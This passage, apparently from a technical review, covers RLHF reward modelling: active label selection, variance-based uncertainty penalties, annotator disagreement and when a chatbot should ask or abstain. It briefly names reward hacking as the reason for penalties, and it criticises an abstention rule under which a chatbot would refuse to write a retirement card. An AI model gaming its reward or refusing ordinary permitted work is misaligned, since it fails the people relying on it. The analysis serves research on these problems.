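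In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) updated the reward model and the chatbot together as labels arrived. With fewer than 20,000 simulated labels, their method matched a standard one that used 200,000. This tenfold saving partly reflects a change to the training rule and the benefit of labelling newer responses, since the standard method labelled only responses from the original chatbot. The paper also projects a thousandfold saving at a million labels, but this is an extrapolation. In *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Li and Yan (2025) give theoretical support for focusing labels on the reward differences that matter most for improving the chatbot.

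Another strategy is to label pairs with a large predicted gap in quality. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) generated candidates with 30 language models, used an ensemble of heads to choose a pair for each prompt, and had an AI judge label it. Its two methods for finding large gaps did better than infomax and double Thompson sampling, and matched or beat earlier datasets with as little as a sixth of the labels. Such pairs make good training data for a chatbot, but people probably agree about most of them, so a developer who labels only these pairs will learn little about disagreement.

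Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) report the clearest negative result in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. They trained chatbots of up to 7 billion parameters by direct preference optimisation, using labels from AI judges. Active selection did not consistently improve win rate over random selection, and each training cycle took about 20 times as long. It did help Gemma-2B, a fragile model. In one setting, that model's accuracy on general benchmarks fell by an average of 9.6 points with random selection, because some runs collapsed, but hardly changed with active selection.

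The rule they tested picks prompts to which the chatbot might give many different responses, then picks the pairs with the largest reward margins, which are the ones the model predicts most confidently. It therefore doesn't measure ignorance about preferences. The result is evidence against that rule, and perhaps against expecting much from any selection method when the chatbot is already good, but it doesn't test mutual information.

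Of these studies, only Melo and colleagues' used human labels, and active learning could be harder when people's preferences differ. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), which studies simulated control tasks, suggests that crowd-sourced labels may combine several distinct sets of preferences that its methods struggle to capture. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, points out that developers can choose annotators as well as comparisons. Choosing annotators makes most sense where people disagree. A hundred more anonymous labels on the Pell Grant comparison would only confirm that 20 per cent of customers want the information, while a few labels from customers of known income would show which customers want it.

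### Penalising uncertain scores

To discourage reward hacking, a developer can subtract a penalty for uncertainty:

penalised score = r − k u,

where u is the standard deviation of the score across an ensemble and k is a chosen multiplier. Suppose the golf joke scores 2 with a standard deviation of 2, and the sincere verse scores 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5. With k = 1, the penalised scores are 0 and 0.5, and training favours the verse.

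*Towards Reliable Alignment* (Banerjee and Gopalan, 2024) and its 2025 successor, *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, began by measuring disagreement among ten reward models trained with the same settings on about 50,000 comparisons, although the ten were heads on a single shared language model. On each of four test sets, the variance of the ten scores for a preferred response averaged more than 4, a standard deviation of about 2. The score margins between responses also varied, so the heads didn't differ only by a constant. If a margin had a standard deviation of 2, one standard deviation either side of an even split would cover choice probabilities from 12 to 88 per cent. In one example, the ten scores varied widely for a correct answer about who created Superman. People have little reason to disagree about such an answer, so most of that spread is probably model ignorance.

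Their penalty makes it more costly for the chatbot to move towards an uncertain response. They keep the usual objective, the average score minus β times the drift from the original chatbot, but weight each response's part of the drift by the variance of its score, σ²:

average of [r − β σ² log(π / π₀)],

where π is the trained chatbot's probability of giving the response and π₀ is the original's. If the original gives the joke and the verse equally often and β is 1, ordinary training raises the joke's share to 73 per cent. The weighted version lowers it to 26 per cent.

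Both papers give the solution as π₀ multiplied by e raised to the power r/(βσ²), which is correct only when every response has the same variance. In the example, the formula gives the joke a probability of 3 per cent, but the true solution gives it 26 per cent. Lowering both scores by one unit changes no predicted choice and leaves the true solution at 26 per cent, but it raises the formula's result to 56 per cent. The error doesn't affect the experiments, which trained on the objective itself.

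In the 2024 experiment, Banerjee and Gopalan trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to continue the openings of film reviews. They trained 40 versions with the penalty and compared them with others trained by the ordinary method, using a larger reward model to evaluate them.

| | Average reward | Variance between chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 0.19 | 0.002 |
| Ordinary training | 0.34 | 0.06 |
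| Variance-weighted training | 0.22 | 0.012 |

The penalty made the results more consistent but removed four fifths of the improvement. It may not have reduced the risk of scoring below the original chatbot. If the rewards followed bell curves with these means and variances, 39 per cent of the penalised chatbots would score below the original's 0.19, compared with 27 per cent of the ordinary ones.

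The 2025 results are better. With 80 chatbots per method, the share of GPT-2 chatbots that did worse than the original fell from 29 to 5 per cent, and the average reward didn't fall. In six further pairings of a language model and a source of rewards, the share fell by 5 to 29 percentage points. The papers also prove that the penalty cannot raise this risk in a simplified version of the problem. The proof assumes independent errors of known variance, so it doesn't cover errors that all ten heads share.

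Singha discounts for both kinds of uncertainty at once. The April 2026 method divides an action's estimated value by a term that grows with both:

adjusted value = μ / (1 + λ(α σ_m + β σ_h)),

where μ is the average value across an ensemble, σ_m is the ensemble's standard deviation and σ_h is the standard deviation of three annotators' ratings. The main experiments set λ to 2 and both weights to 0.5. In a ten-by-ten grid world, the agent could reach a goal worth 10 points or collect 4 points in traps that were really harmful. Over the last 100 episodes, a standard learner visited the traps about 4,290 times and the discounted learner 274 times. In a smaller test, trap visits fell from 16 to 4 when the agent discounted only for ensemble disagreement, to 9 when it discounted only for annotator disagreement, and to about zero with both.

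The annotators were simulated, and one was designed to give much noisier ratings at the traps than elsewhere, so their disagreement marked the traps. The experiment shows that discounting helps if people disagree where the reward is wrong, but it provides no evidence that real people do.

Dividing by uncertainty also requires a meaningful zero, which scores learned from comparisons don't have. If all of the spread in the example is ensemble disagreement, the joke and the verse tie at 0.67. Adding one unit to both scores puts the verse ahead, and subtracting one puts the joke ahead. Division also makes harmful actions look better when their values are uncertain. An action valued at −10 rises to −2 if its two standard deviations add up to 4. A developer training a chatbot would do better to subtract a penalty based on the uncertainty in the score difference between each response and a fixed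 reference response.

### The dispute over penalising disagreement

Singha treats disagreement among annotators, like disagreement within an ensemble, as a sign that the reward may be wrong. The 2025 paper does something similar in the six further pairings. It asks a language model for the range of style scores that a diverse population would give a text, and takes the middle of the range as the true reward. A text that everyone scores near 50 therefore has the same true reward as one that half of people score near 0 and half near 100, but the penalty makes the chatbot less likely to produce the divisive one.

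The joke and the verse show why the two cases differ. Suppose the average value of responses to this prompt varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1.

If the spread comes from the model's ignorance, the joke's score of 2 is a rough measurement with a typical error of 2. The best estimate of the joke's average value is 2/(1 + 2²) = 0.4, because such a high measurement is probably an overestimate. The best estimate for the verse is 1/(1 + 0.5²) = 0.8.

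If the spread comes from disagreement among people, the model has plenty of data and its averages of 2 for the joke and 1 for the verse are correct. Half of people value the joke at 4 and half at 0, while nearly everyone values the verse at about 1.

| | Spread is ignorance | Spread is disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Average value of the joke | 0.4 | 2 |
| Average value of the verse | 0.8 | 1 |
| Better on average | Verse | Joke |
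| Choice after the penalty | Verse | Verse |

In the ignorance case, the penalty corrects a likely error, though a reward model that has already shrunk its scores in this way needs a smaller penalty or none. In the disagreement case, the score has no error to correct, and the penalty takes about 3 units from each person who would love the joke to save about 1 unit for each person who wouldn't. Someone who cares most about the worst-off recipient might accept that trade, but better data can't settle the choice because it depends on whose interests count.

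The argument for penalising disagreement is stronger when a response would badly hurt some people. Comparisons don't show how strongly people prefer one response to another, so a response that pleases most people slightly and seriously harms a few can still score highly. A wide spread of scores is one of the few signs of this problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues' risk-averse scoring roughly halved how often their categorical model preferred a harmful response.

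The same penalty can hurt a minority that needs something unusual. In the college admissions example, where the grant information helps a fifth of customers by 10 units and harms the rest by 1, the average advantage is 1.2 and the standard deviation is 4.4. With k = 1, the penalised score is −3.2, so the assistant leaves the information out. A response that harmed a fifth of customers by 10 units and helped the rest by 1 would have the same standard deviation, so the standard deviation doesn't show whether the minority needs the response or would be harmed by it.

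Using a low percentile of the actual distribution is only a partial solution. The 10th percentile is −1 for the grant information and −10 for the harmful response, so the measure distinguishes them. But the assistant still omits the grant information, because other content scores zero and a low percentile doesn't reflect how much the minority gains.

Penalties also push a chatbot towards bland answers, because inoffensive responses have the smallest spread. With β = 0.5, lowering a score by 2 makes a response about 55 times less likely relative to the others, so people who would have liked it may never see it.

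Measuring harm directly seems better than inferring it from disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues' harmlessness-only model resisted jailbreaks much better than their risk-averse models did, and a developer can use such a model alongside one that judges helpfulness. The penalty for uncertainty can then apply only to the model's ignorance, so the chatbot can keep a range of responses on matters of taste. Pairwise-calibrated ensembles are one way to preserve that range.

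### Answering a user

If people divide into firm camps, a chatbot talking to one person only needs to know which camp that person belongs to, and a single question can settle that. In the disagreement example, giving everyone the joke produces an average value of 2. Asking first lets the chatbot give the joke to the half who value it at 4 and the verse to the rest, which raises the average to 2.5. The question is worth asking if the user's time and annoyance amount to less than half a unit of value.

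Personalisation avoids repeating the question, but the model then has to learn each user's tastes from few labels, so some of the choice randomness becomes model ignorance. The college assistant could ask once about family income. Alternatively, it could mention the grant to everyone in one sentence, which is useful when asking about income is sensitive.

If the randomness comes from one person's changing moods, last month's answer is a poor guide, and the chatbot should ask again or show both cards. If people don't care which card they get, asking wastes their time. The repeated labels and "no preference" buttons described earlier are useful even after training because they show which kinds of prompt justify a question.

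Referring a decision to a human reviewer helps mainly with model ignorance. A reviewer who knows what people want can correct the model, but when people are evenly split between two responses, the reviewer's choice only adds one more opinion. Singha suggests that an agent should abstain when its total uncertainty is large relative to the expected value. A chatbot following that rule would refuse to write a retirement card because people have different tastes in jokes. Abstaining makes more sense when ignorance is high and a wrong answer could do serious harm, as with a question about drug doses that is unlike anything in the training data.
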